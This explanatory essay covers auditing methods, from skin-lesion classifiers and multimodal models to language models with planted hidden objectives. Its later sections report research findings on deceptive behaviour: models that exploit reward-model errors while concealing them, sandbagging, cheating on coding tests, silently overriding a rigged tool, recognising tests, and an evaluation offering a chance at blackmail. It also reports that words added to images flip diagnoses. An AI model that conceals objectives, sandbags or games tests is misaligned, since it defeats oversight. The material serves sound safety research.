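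A method that rejects every null case can still be wrong about real ones. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a common way of labelling features inside language models, which names each feature after the word most strongly associated with it. The method rejected all 16 null features. But when the researchers removed the features it had accepted, only 45% clearly mattered more for predicting the associated word than for other predictions. The labels were still informative, since only 0.5% of comparison features passed the same test.

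### Why 18 null classifiers are too few

To find out whether a melanoma classifier's response to a knob is unusually large, an auditor can count the null classifiers that respond at least as strongly:

*p* = (1 + null classifiers with an effect at least as large) / (1 + all null classifiers)

If the diagnoses in the training data made no difference, the melanoma classifier would have a 1 in 19 chance of showing a larger effect than all 18 null classifiers. Even an enormous effect can't give a *p* below 1/19, or 0.053. The smallest possible *p* is 0.05 with 19 null classifiers and 0.01 with 99. These values count the melanoma classifier in both the numerator and the denominator. Leaving it out would give 0/18, or zero, which would wrongly suggest that chance couldn't have produced the result. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) reports that many software packages contain this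 mistake.

Rahman and colleagues instead checked whether the average effect in six melanoma classifiers was above the 95th percentile of the null classifiers. With only 18 values, that percentile depends mainly on the highest two. The average effect of pigmentation was 1.01 standard deviations, only slightly above the null classifiers' 95th percentile of 0.88 but well above their average of 0.23. The effects of scar-like areas and blood vessels also exceeded their 95th percentiles, but the effect of pigment network didn't.

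The pigmentation result is more convincing because it held up when the researchers trained new classifiers. The knob raised the melanoma logit in all 15 classifiers trained on ISIC 2020 images, by an average of 3.12, and in all six trained on HAM10000. The result for scar-like areas was much less reliable. Only one of the six HAM10000 classifiers had a clear increase from both starting points based on real images.

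### Why the regression passed and still disagreed

The regression on concept scores recovered the target of all 28 matched controls and gave the most consistent results between retrained classifiers. But its results for the melanoma classifiers conflicted with those of the counterfactual audit. In the regression, blood vessels had the strongest association with the logit in all six main classifiers, and scar-like areas had a negative association. In the counterfactual audit, increasing the blood vessels raised the logit by only 0.29 on average, while increasing the scar-like areas raised it by 2.17.

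The matched controls couldn't have exposed the regression's main weakness. A classifier trained on matched images gains little from using anything except its target, so the concept it responds to is also the one that best predicts its output. The melanoma classifiers were trained on ordinary images, in which the concepts often occur together, so a concept could predict their output even if they didn't respond to it.

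Suppose a melanoma classifier uses only the irregularity of a lesion's border, and its logit rises by 2 for each standard deviation of irregularity. Border irregularity isn't one of the measured concepts, but it has a correlation of 0.5 with the blood-vessel score. A regression of the logit on that score alone would give a slope of 2 × 0.5 = 1 per standard deviation, even though adding vessels to an image without changing the border would not change the logit.

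Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, found a similar weakness in TCAV. They trained a network to tell horizontal from vertical bars, with 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical ones green. Changing a bar's colour didn't change the network's prediction, but TCAV gave colour the highest possible score. When the colours were balanced, TCAV correctly scored colour as unimportant, so a test using only balanced data would have missed the problem.

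Goyal and colleagues also warned that an image generator can learn the same correlations from its training data, which would cause cross-talk between concepts. To measure its effect, Rahman and colleagues related changes in each melanoma classifier's logit to changes in all seven concept scores and in colour. On this analysis, the added blood vessels did raise the logit, but the vessel knob also lowered other concepts, which partly cancelled the increase. The classifiers may therefore respond to vessels, as the regression indicated.

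The same analysis eases the earlier worry that the veil caused the pigmentation result. It attributed only 3% to 18% of that effect to the veil, and more to pigmentation and colour. In 31 image sequences where pigmentation changed more than any other concept, the logit still rose by about 2. But the measured changes explained only 10% to 29% of the variation in the logits, so something unmeasured could still be responsible. The analysis also failed on two of the four controls for scar-like areas, and the disagreement about that concept remains unexplained.

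### Limits of the experiment

At 128 by 128 pixels, the images lose much of the fine detail that dermatologists look for. The melanoma classifiers were also poor at telling generated melanomas from generated benign lesions, with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.68. They may therefore respond differently to a knob than to the same change in a real photograph.

Rahman and colleagues wrote each rule before the run that tested it, but chose the matched design after the first test failed. They devised the margins and the cross-talk analysis after seeing results, so both need testing on new classifiers. They published a digital fingerprint of some rules, but acknowledge that it can't prove when they wrote them. The comparison also slightly favours the counterfactual audit, because they didn't run TCAV on the second set of matched controls or on the 17 later null classifiers.

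Unlike in the DeGrave audit, no dermatologist examined the generated images, so a higher blood-vessel score may not mean that a doctor would see blood vessels. All the targets were clinical concepts, so the experiment doesn't show how well any of the three methods would detect a classifier's reliance on ink or rulers.

### Steps for an artifact audit

Artifacts should be easier to test than clinical concepts, because researchers can add them without a generator. A photograph and a copy with a ruler pasted in form an almost perfectly matched pair. *GraphDerm* (2025) identified 19,627 ruler-free ISIC images for adding synthetic rulers. An auditor could also use the outlines from Wegley and colleagues to cut out real ink and rulers and paste them elsewhere. Their files combine rulers and hair in one outline, so the auditor would first have to separate the two.

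The auditor would first write down which artifacts to test, what effect counts as reliance and how many controls must pass. The auditor would then train two kinds of positive control, one that detects the artifact itself and one that diagnoses melanoma but has learned to use the artifact as a shortcut to a known degree. The networks that Rane and colleagues trained with different numbers of planted lenses are examples of the second kind. The auditor would confirm each control's reliance on the artifact by editing images.

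Some positive controls should use rulers that were in the original photographs, because a network trained on pasted ones might learn to detect the edges left by pasting. The auditor would match images with and without rulers on diagnosis, clinic, hair, dark corners and any other artifacts, then check the balance with a second set of labels. The choice of labels could matter a lot, because existing counts of rulers in the 2019 ISIC images differ widely.

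Each edit also needs a test for cross-talk, meaning unintended changes to other features. Adding a ruler should raise the score of a separate ruler detector but leave the scores for ink, hair, dark corners and colour almost unchanged. A dermatologist who doesn't know what was edited could look at a sample of the edited images and report anything else that looks different.

Null classifiers trained on shuffled labels aren't enough, because a network that has learned nothing about melanoma may respond to a ruler differently from one that diagnoses melanoma well without using rulers. The auditor should therefore also train melanoma classifiers on images in which rulers are equally common beside benign and malignant lesions, and confirm that adding a ruler barely changes their output. Reaching *p* = 0.05 for one artifact would require at least 19 null classifiers of each kind. Testing four artifacts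 would require at least 79 of each kind if the threshold is divided by four.

Finally, the auditor would run every interpretability method on all of these networks, using one set of test images in which rulers are balanced and another in which they are strongly correlated with melanoma. A good method should report the ruler in both sets when the network uses it and in neither when it doesn't. The auditor should publish the standardised margins, the number of targets recovered and the number of false alarms.

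## Auditing multimodal models that read skin images

The controls in the previous section require an auditor to train new classifiers, which isn't practical with a multimodal model such as ChatGPT or Gemini. A user uploads a photograph and asks whether the lesion is benign or malignant.

A multimodal model's task is set by the question in its prompt, so rewording the question can make the model a slightly different classifier. Developers rarely publish the training images, so an auditor can't count how many melanomas had ink beside them. Outsiders also can't see a commercial model's activations or gradients, which rules out most attribution maps and concept tests.

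A multimodal model has no melanoma logit. Instead, it gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. An auditor can use the probability of the word "malignant" as a score:

*S*(*x*, *q*) = (1/*L*) Σₜ ln P(tokenₜ | *x*, *q*, earlier tokens)

Here *x* is the photograph, *q* is the prompt and *L* is the number of tokens in "malignant". If the word has two tokens with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9, the score *S*(*x*, *q*) is (−1.61 − 0.11)/2 = −0.86. The model's reliance on ink is *S*(*x*, *q*) − *S*(*x′*, *q*), where *x′* is the same photograph without the ink. This difference could be large with one prompt and zero with another.

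### Skin tone and examples in the prompt

A prompt can include example photographs with their correct diagnoses, a method called in-context learning even though it doesn't change the network's weights. Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *BiasICL* with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used ordinary photographs from Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a biopsy-confirmed collection from Stanford clinics, and compared the lightest skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale (I and II) with the darkest (V and VI).

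The models called lesions malignant more often when more of the examples were malignant. When malignant examples were more common for one skin tone, the models also predicted malignancy more often for that skin tone, with gaps of up to about 30 percentage points.

The researchers then made malignant lesions equally common among the examples for both skin tones. GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, still changed, rising for dark skin and falling for light skin. It did so whether the examples showed only dark skin, only light skin or an equal mix. More examples of dark skin can't alone explain the change, because examples of light skin had the same effect.

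The test images included only 13 malignant lesions of each skin tone, so a few changed answers could affect the scores a lot. Xu and colleagues didn't identify the cause, but suggested that future work with open models could do so.

### Ranking 20,000 words

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Visual Concept Ranking (VCR), a method for finding which visual features a model uses with a particular prompt. VCR needs access to the model's internals, so the researchers looked for an open model that behaved like GPT-4o. They found that OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, a small model with about 3 billion parameters, also got better on dark skin and worse on light skin when the prompt contained examples.

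The auditor supplies photographs, which don't need labels, and a long list of words. Janizek and colleagues used the 20,000 most common English words and added dermatology terms. An image-text model called OpenCLIP gives photograph *i* a label for word *k*:

*y*ᵢₖ = cos(embedding of photograph *i*, embedding of word *k*)

The auditor then runs each photograph through the multimodal model with the rest of the prompt fixed, and records the activations *a*ᵢ of one layer at the last token of the prompt. For each word, a regression finds the weights that best predict the labels from the activations:

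*w*ₖ = the *w* that minimises Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ · *w* − *y*ᵢₖ)² + λ|*w*|²

The layer has thousands of units but there are only hundreds of photographs, so many sets of weights could fit the labels perfectly. The last term picks out one set by penalising large weights. Dividing *w*ₖ by its length gives a concept activation vector (CAV), *v*ₖ.

The word's importance is the average change in the score for a small step along this vector:

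ψₖ = (1/*N*) Σᵢ ∇*S*(*a*ᵢ) · *v*ₖ

where *N* is the number of photographs and ∇*S* is the list of derivatives of the score with respect to the activations. Suppose the changes for three photographs are 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2. VCR reports their average, 0.1. Unlike TCAV, it takes the size of each change into account, but positive and negative changes can still cancel.

Finally, the program repeats the process with resampled sets of photographs and uses a t-test to check whether each word's average importance differs from zero. It divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of words, so with 20,000 words, *p* must be below 0.0000025.

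This test is less strict than it looks because the runs resample the same photographs, so more runs lower *p* without adding evidence. Suppose a word has an importance of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.1, which would normally be unconvincing. With 100 runs, the t-test divides 0.1 by 0.1/√100 and gets 10, which passes easily. A very small *p* is therefore weak evidence that the word would matter for new photographs.

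The method is fast, however. It took 60 to 90 seconds for one layer on a single graphics card, and increasing the list from 500 to 20,000 words added only 8 seconds.

### Drawings with known answers

Janizek and colleagues tested VCR on simple drawings that differed in eight ways, such as red or green, square or circle, and left or right. They trained copies of OpenFlamingo-4B to label the drawings "positive" or "negative" and varied how well each feature predicted the label. They then measured each feature's true effect on 200 balanced test drawings:

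effect = mean P(positive) with the feature − mean P(positive) without it

Over 800 comparisons, the correlation between VCR's scores and the true effects was 0.53, so the scores explained about 28% of the variation. The correlation was above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs of features. VCR failed on the other two, left/right and top/bottom, so it would be a poor way to check whether a model relies on the position of a ruler. An attribution map could show that more easily.

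Two of the expected words, "empty" and "filled", had no significant effect for hollow and solid shapes, but "loops" and "spots" did. The researchers used the latter pair in their results after seeing both words near the top of the ranking. An auditor would use the method the same way, but it probably makes the correlation look somewhat better than choosing the words in advance would.

A simpler method, similar to an audit with the image-text model MONET, did slightly better than VCR in this test. It measures only the correlation between a word's similarity to each drawing and the multimodal model's output.

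In a second test of VCR and the correlational method, one feature always predicted the label. The other appeared in 10% of positive and 90% of negative training drawings, but in 80% of positive and 20% of negative drawings in the auditing dataset. A network that used the second feature should have learned to treat it as a sign of "negative". VCR gave it a negative score in 92% of 60 cases, compared with 18% for the correlational method.

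The 92% may be slightly too high. Because the first feature predicted the training labels perfectly, some networks may not have used the second one. For those networks the right score would have been zero, but the researchers counted any negative score as correct. The correlational method still did much worse, since it usually reported a positive effect that nothing in the training would have led the network to learn.

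This test also partly answers the objection behind ICON, that CAVs can make a concept the model doesn't use look important if it correlates with the diagnosis in the auditing dataset. The second feature had a correlation of about 0.6 with the label, and VCR still usually got the direction right. A regression can separate two correlated features if the network encodes both clearly.

But the second feature predicted the training labels, so encoding it was useful to these networks. A test with a feature that the network never learned to use is still missing. In that case, as with linear probes, the regression could predict the word "ruler" from the diagnosis, and VCR could wrongly report that rulers matter.

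### "Tattoo" and "purpura"

Janizek and colleagues used VCR to look for differences between light and dark skin, with and without examples in the prompt. For OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, the words that raised the malignancy score included "tattoo" or "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin) in every setting except light skin with examples.

The photographs that matched these words best showed blue or purple ink marks, not tattoos or bleeding. The words led to an artifact, but someone had to look at the photographs to recognise it.

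This led to the prediction that ink would raise the malignancy score for dark skin whether or not the prompt included example photographs, but for light skin only when it had none. To test this, the researchers used Gemini 3 to generate pictures of skin without lesions, drew four purple dots at random places on each, and compared the score for "malignant" with and without the dots. The prompt with examples contained 4 malignant and 12 benign photographs, balanced between light and dark skin.

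The results matched the prediction in all four settings. This is better evidence than a single confirmed effect, because VCR also correctly indicated where the dots would matter less. The differences between settings also mean that an audit's findings with one prompt may not hold with another. If an auditor had tested only light skin with examples in the prompt, the model would have seemed unaffected by ink.

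The researchers suggest that ink may have been distributed differently among the examples of light and dark skin. If the light-skinned examples included benign lesions with ink, for instance, the model could have treated ink as uninformative for light skin. An auditor could test this by changing only which of the example lesions have ink.

To measure how much the examples change the model's reliance, the auditor would subtract one effect of the dots from the other:

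change = (effect of dots with examples) − (effect of dots without examples)

Janizek and colleagues estimated the effects separately. A clear effect in one setting and no clear effect in another doesn't establish that the two effects differ, so the difference between them needs its own margin of error.

### What the dots may have changed

The dots leave the rest of the picture unchanged, but a dark purple circle on otherwise healthy skin might look like a lesion. Brown dots of the same size, or purple lines, would help show whether the model was responding to ink. Adding ink to real photographs of lesions would be better still, since the question is whether ink changes the diagnosis of a lesion.

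The score for "malignant" can also rise when the dots make the model more likely to give any diagnosis, without favouring cancer. Suppose the dots raise the probability of "malignant" from 0.2 to 0.3 and the probability of "benign" from 0.4 to 0.6. The score for "malignant" rises by ln(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41, although "benign" is still twice as likely. Subtracting the score for "benign" from the score for "malignant" would avoid this problem.

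Even if the model relies on ink, that may not explain the difference between skin tones. Losing a useful clue could explain why the model got worse on light skin when given examples, but not why it got better on dark skin, where ink mattered with both prompts. A direct test would be to remove the ink from the DDI photographs and see whether the difference remains.

VCR also produced evidence of reliance on body site. For OpenFlamingo-4B, "collar", "neck" and "teeth" lowered the malignancy score, and the matching photographs showed faces and necks. "Hair" corresponded to scalps. In generated images, the score was lower for faces and scalps than for plain skin, as predicted. These images differ in texture, lighting and hair as well as body site, so it isn't clear which the model used. Body site can also be medically relevant, so relying on it isn't necessarily a shortcut.

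### Tests of commercial models

VCR can't run on commercial models that don't provide their derivatives. Many of these models don't report token probabilities either, so Xu and colleagues had to use the written answers. Written answers can miss an artifact's effect, because the artifact could raise the probability of "malignant" considerably without changing the answer. An auditor can repeat the question and count how often the model answers "malignant", but detecting a rise from 50% to 60% for one photograph would take nearly 400 queries with the artifact and as many without it.

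A web interface hides even more from researchers. In *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro this way, so they couldn't see or control how the systems compressed the photographs, what hidden instructions they added or which settings they used to choose an answer. These are black-box tests, which use only the model's inputs and outputs.

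Researchers asked ChatGPT and Gemini for the three most likely diagnoses for each of the 656 DDI photographs, then repeated this with the patient's correct skin type in the prompt and with two wrong ones. Stating the skin type didn't significantly improve accuracy. For 97 malignant lesions on light or dark skin, they also tested the most extreme wrong label, such as describing light skin as dark. ChatGPT omitted the correct diagnosis more often with this label, with an odds ratio of 5.0 (*p* = 0.043). These figures imply about ten lesions went from caught to missed and two went the other way. The evidence is weak because the researchers didn't correct this exploratory test for the number of tests they ran, and Gemini showed no significant change.

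Artifacts in the photograph itself can have much larger effects, at least when they contain words. In April 2026, Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026, *AI in Dermato-Oncology*) showed images of 26 melanomas and 26 harmless moles to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. They then added one small word to a corner of each image, "benign" for melanomas and "malign" for moles.

| Model | Accuracy without the word | Accuracy with the word |
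|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.2% | 0% |

The models must have been following the word, because their answers changed in both directions. Putting the word in the file's metadata instead had almost the same effect. The models' reported confidence stayed about the same or rose, and they nearly always gave the same wrong answer when asked again. A user who repeated the question to check the diagnosis would therefore have found it more convincing.

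This was a worst case because whoever added the word knew the diagnosis. The result is also weak evidence about ink or rulers, which don't name a diagnosis as the word "benign" does. Tests of ordinary skin-image artifacts in commercial multimodal models seem to be rare, although they would be simple to run. An auditor could upload photographs with and without purple ink, using prompts with and without examples. This would also show whether the OpenFlamingo result applies to larger models, whose accuracy may change in the same way for a different reason.

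### Whether the written reasoning mentions the artifact

An auditor could ask a multimodal model why it called a lesion malignant, but experiments with other kinds of image suggest that such explanations are unreliable evidence about artifacts. Güler and colleagues asked the models only for short answers on a form, so their results don't show whether the models would have mentioned the added word.

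Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, asked open models about the colour of a shape and added marks that pointed to a wrong answer. They examined 50 pictures for which Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly without the marks. With the marks, the model chose the suggested wrong answer for 44, and its reasoning didn't mention the marks for 40 of these. In one case, it reported that a purple shape was red, as if it had observed the colour itself.

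When the researchers also added a misleading text hint, the model gave the wrong answer for 49 of the 50 pictures. Its reasoning mentioned the text hint in 40 of these cases but the marks in only 8. An auditor who counted any mention of a hint would have greatly overestimated how complete the explanations were. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, followed the marks in only 8 of 48 pictures and mentioned them in 6 of those, so the results for one model may not apply to another.

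The 2025 paper *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* also reports large differences between models and between types of bias. It describes reasoning that abruptly switches to the answer a bias favours, sometimes without explanation. Such a switch could be a useful warning even if the model never mentions the artifact.

Explanations can also mention an artifact that made little difference to the answer. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed arrows, boxes and similar marks from 200 medical images. Some models often mentioned the marks but lost little accuracy without them. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, lost 3.55 percentage points. In 14.3% of the runs where its explanation used a mark, its answer was correct with the mark and wrong without it.

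Asking for a fuller explanation doesn't necessarily keep an artifact from misleading the model. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give its evidence and acknowledge any hints, it still gave the wrong answer for 39 of 40 pictures, even though it mentioned a hint in every wrong answer. An auditor therefore needs to edit the image, whatever the explanation mentions.

The edit needs a control because the model may respond to any change to the image. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) keeps the question fixed and compares erasing the relevant area of an image with altering a random place or a ring around that area. For ink, an auditor could remove the ink from one copy of a photograph and retouch a similar area of plain skin in another. If both edits change the answer equally often, the ink probably isn't the reason it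 changes.

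## Auditing language models with planted hidden behaviours

An auditor can see a hint in a prompt and remove it. Other influences on a language model's answers are harder to see, such as a tendency to agree with users who are wrong, or to favour one country when discussing policy. Researchers test methods for finding such tendencies much as Rane and colleagues tested methods for finding a planted microscope lens. One group trains a model to have a particular behaviour and checks that it does. Auditors who don't know what the behaviour is then try to find it.

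### The blind auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, ran a test of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), but planted an objective rather than a single habit. Developers train chat models partly with a reward model, a second network that scores answers by imitating human judgement. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving a high score to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that described the errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

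The model went on to exploit errors outside those 47. The 52 behaviours have only the supposed high scores in common, so the researchers concluded that the model had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. Like adding and removing a lens before an audit, this check established what the auditors ought to find. At first the model readily stated the objective when asked, so the researchers also trained it not to.

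Four teams investigated the model, three of them with access to a sample of its training data. After exploring freely, each team was told about one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Only the three teams with training data succeeded.

The successful teams succeeded by finding the small set of documents about reward models. They could then read the list of errors or ask the model for everything it had learned about them. Some auditors collected odd answers, such as a sushi recipe with chocolate. Others had the model continue a text that began like a private note about what not to mention, and the continuation sometimes mentioned reward models.

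The best team used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable concept. One researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the active features, and found the documents within 90 minutes.

Anthropic later compared this with semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. The same sentence, used as a query, found the documents equally well. The team's success is therefore poor evidence that the SAE revealed anything semantic search would have missed. The SAE did better in a second comparison. Searching the training data for a chocolate omelette recipe found only recipes, but features for reward-model errors were active while the model wrote such a recipe. Switching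 those features on and off affected whether the model added chocolate.

With only four teams, the game can't separate the effect of training data from differences in skill or luck. The data were also unusually helpful because they included articles explaining the hidden behaviour. A melanoma dataset may contain many images with rulers, but no text explaining that a classifier will use them.

### AuditBench

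In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an automated investigator so they could repeat the test many times. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. The behaviours include flattery, inventing citations about AI safety and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models for each of 14 behaviours, 56 in all. Half of the models learned from 3,000 example conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to disclose its behaviour, using one of two methods. The weaker method trained the model on answers that concealed the behaviour. The stronger one, called KTO, also penalised answers that revealed it. Models that had learned from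 documents disclosed the behaviour in about 51% of answers to unseen test questions before this training, and in about 2% after KTO.

The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could choose which questions to ask and which tools to use. It ended each audit with up to ten guesses, and a second language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set.

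The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. With this black-box tool, a helper model wrote up to 100 different openings at a time, and the audited model continued them as raw text instead of answering a user. Sheshadri and colleagues call a tool with this kind of help "scaffolded".

White-box tools, which use a model's internals, did best on one type of model. The table shows their average success alongside that of chat alone, and gives the results for the best black-box tool.

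| How the model learned the behaviour, and the concealment training | White-box tools, on average | Scaffolded text completion |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, weaker | 46.9%, against 40.2% with chat alone | 86.6% |
| Documents, KTO | 3.5 points below chat alone | 82.6% |
| Conversations, weaker | About the same as chat alone | Modest gain |
| Conversations, KTO | 3.8 points below chat alone | At most 2.1 points above chat alone |

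The 58.0% average combines very different success rates. If the tool succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two types of model trained on documents, it must have averaged about 31% on the other two. A model that has just learned from 40,000 documents about its own behaviour is likely to write something similar when asked to continue a text. The tool may therefore work partly by recovering the training data, which also determined the outcome of the Marks game.

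The agent could find flattery just by chatting with the model, because it appeared in ordinary answers. It had more trouble with behaviours that depend on context. None of the white-box tools helped with the model that praised only Anthropic researchers, but having the model write the user's messages did. Some of the users it invented claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated different users. Among the models with weaker concealment training, this method succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 audits of the model trained on conversations.

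White-box tools did help the agent find some behaviours that it missed with chat alone. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in one of 16 audits with chat alone, eight with an SAE, and 14 with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It did slightly better with two of the black-box tools, succeeding in 15 audits with each.

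### Why good evidence may not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by giving their output directly to a language model. Some tools that did well in this test didn't improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

One cause is that the agent may not use the tool. In two thirds of the audits where the agent could make the model continue raw text, it never did. The helper model helped mainly by doing this for the agent, with many varied openings.

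A tool can also distract the agent. Honesty steering adds a pattern to the model's activations that is meant to make its answers more honest. The steered answers often described misconduct that the model didn't engage in, and the agent investigated these false leads. Its success rate fell from 35.5% without the tool to 22.3% with it.

The agent can see the right evidence and still fail to work out what it means. One planted model cheated on programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. An SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

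A tool can therefore look excellent in a test that skips these steps. If it shows useful evidence for 80% of models, but the agent uses that evidence in only half of those audits and then draws the right conclusion half of the time, it will lead to a correct answer in only 20% of audits. In some of the tests without the agent, the judge also already knew the planted behaviour and only had to recognise evidence for it. This is easier than naming an unknown behaviour, just as recovering a known artifact such as a ruler is easier than discovering a new one. A more capable agent might narrow the gap, since Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model.

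### False alarms

The AuditBench success rates don't include a false-alarm rate. The agent's instructions state that the model has a planted behaviour, and the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. The comparison of tools covers only the 56 models with planted behaviours, although the researchers checked that unmodified Llama shows each behaviour less often than those models do.

Auditing unmodified Llama in the same way would show how often the ten guesses match a behaviour by chance. If the guesses included flattery in 12 of 16 audits of the unmodified model, finding flattery in 12 of 16 audits of the flattering model would not be evidence that the audits had detected the planted behaviour. The unmodified model would serve as a control for AuditBench, as null classifiers did for the audit of Rahman and colleagues.

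The auditor's instructions in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) are better in one respect, because they say that the model "may" have a planted behaviour and allow the answer that it has none. But the auditor is also asked to decide even when the evidence is weak, which could encourage false alarms.

False alarms had a large effect in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which auditors looked for models that deliberately do badly on tests, known as sandbagging. The auditors used probes that score activations as honest or deceptive. The probes gave consistently high deception scores for one sandbagging model, but the auditors still didn't trust them enough to rely on them. The team that trained the models had given two of them distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives, and these also set off the probes. The auditors could see that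 the habits were responsible but couldn't correct for them. A ruler in a skin-lesion image causes a similar problem if an attribution map highlights it whether or not the classifier uses it.

Models with planted behaviours also need to be checked for unplanned ones. Sheshadri and colleagues searched 11,060 audit transcripts and found that some models finished their answer and then wrote the user's reply as well. The cause was a mistake in the KTO data, where an average of 11.2% of the training pairs used a user's message as the example of a good answer. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Without this check, an auditor could have failed the test for reporting a real, reproducible behaviour that nobody had planted.

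A planted behaviour may also be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model than the Llama used in the main experiments. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to suitable prompts, and at a rate more than 20 percentage points above that of unmodified Qwen. Only seven passed. If an audit fails on one of the other six, the cause might be a weakly planted behaviour rather than the audit method.

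Medical researchers have begun to combine these precautions. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model audits programs that make predictions about patients. The researchers planted three kinds of flaw, included positive and negative controls, and set the scoring rules before the first run. They also compared the language model with simpler methods, including an audit script written for the purpose.

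### Natural language autoencoders

The best results for white-box tools come from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under audit. The first turns an activation *h* into a short text *z*. The second, *R*, tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. Training reduces the average error:

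loss = average of |*h* − *R*(*z*)|²

The text has to carry information about the activation, or the second part couldn't reconstruct it. The researchers report the share of the variance that the reconstruction explains:

share explained = 1 − loss / (average of |*h* − *h̄*|²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the error is 30% of what it would be if *R* always returned the average.

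The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers get readable text by first training both parts on summaries written by Claude. Unlike TCAV, the method doesn't need a list of concepts. Its output is also already in words, unlike an SAE feature.

In a test of NLAs, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 audited a version of the model from the Marks game. Agents with an NLA could identify the hidden objective without access to any training data, whereas the human team had failed without that access. SAEs didn't reliably help. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's description of the activations mentioned known reward-model biases.

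This is impressive, but the test favoured the NLA in several ways. Both parts started as copies of the audited model, so they had inherited whatever it learned from the documents about reward models. The researchers also trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the idea connecting them, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. Finally, the researchers changed an earlier study's grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals. The change was reasonable because the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it makes comparison with older results harder.

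The NLA also made no difference when agents could search the early training data, which contained the crucial documents. Agents with access to all the training data did worse than those with only the early part. They mostly searched the later data, apparently because they expected the problem to have started there.

### Audits of Claude models

Anthropic used NLAs when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Nobody had planted a hidden behaviour in this model, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to check the findings in other ways.

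An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions of one such conversation mentioned Russian well before the answer began. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word "vodka" in the prompt to "champagne". They suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, and later found such examples. Retraining the model without them would test this explanation most directly, but finding them is good evidence for it because the prediction was specific and could easily have been wrong.

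In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance, and they referred to deception at the point where it gave the result. Attribution graphs, which estimate how features inside a model affect its output, confirmed that the model had calculated 491 beforehand and relied on that more than on the tool. They did not confirm the references to deception, which are more worrying.

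The most thorough checks concerned evaluation awareness, where a model's activations represent the current situation as a test. For each conversation, the researchers took NLA descriptions at 50 random points in the model's answers and flagged the conversation if any description mentioned a test. This rule could easily produce false alarms. If 1% of descriptions mentioned a test by mistake, it would flag about 40% of conversations (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395).

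It flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, and both were about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of conversations in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. Making the prompts more realistic usually reduced the number of flags, and steering the activations towards or away from the idea of a test changed it in the expected direction.

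AuditBench lacks controls like these. They make it likely that the NLA detects something related to testing, but they don't show how strongly the model represents the situation as a test. In an evaluation where the model had a chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA flagged fewer conversations than simply reading the model's answers did, probably because the 50 points often missed the relevant passage.

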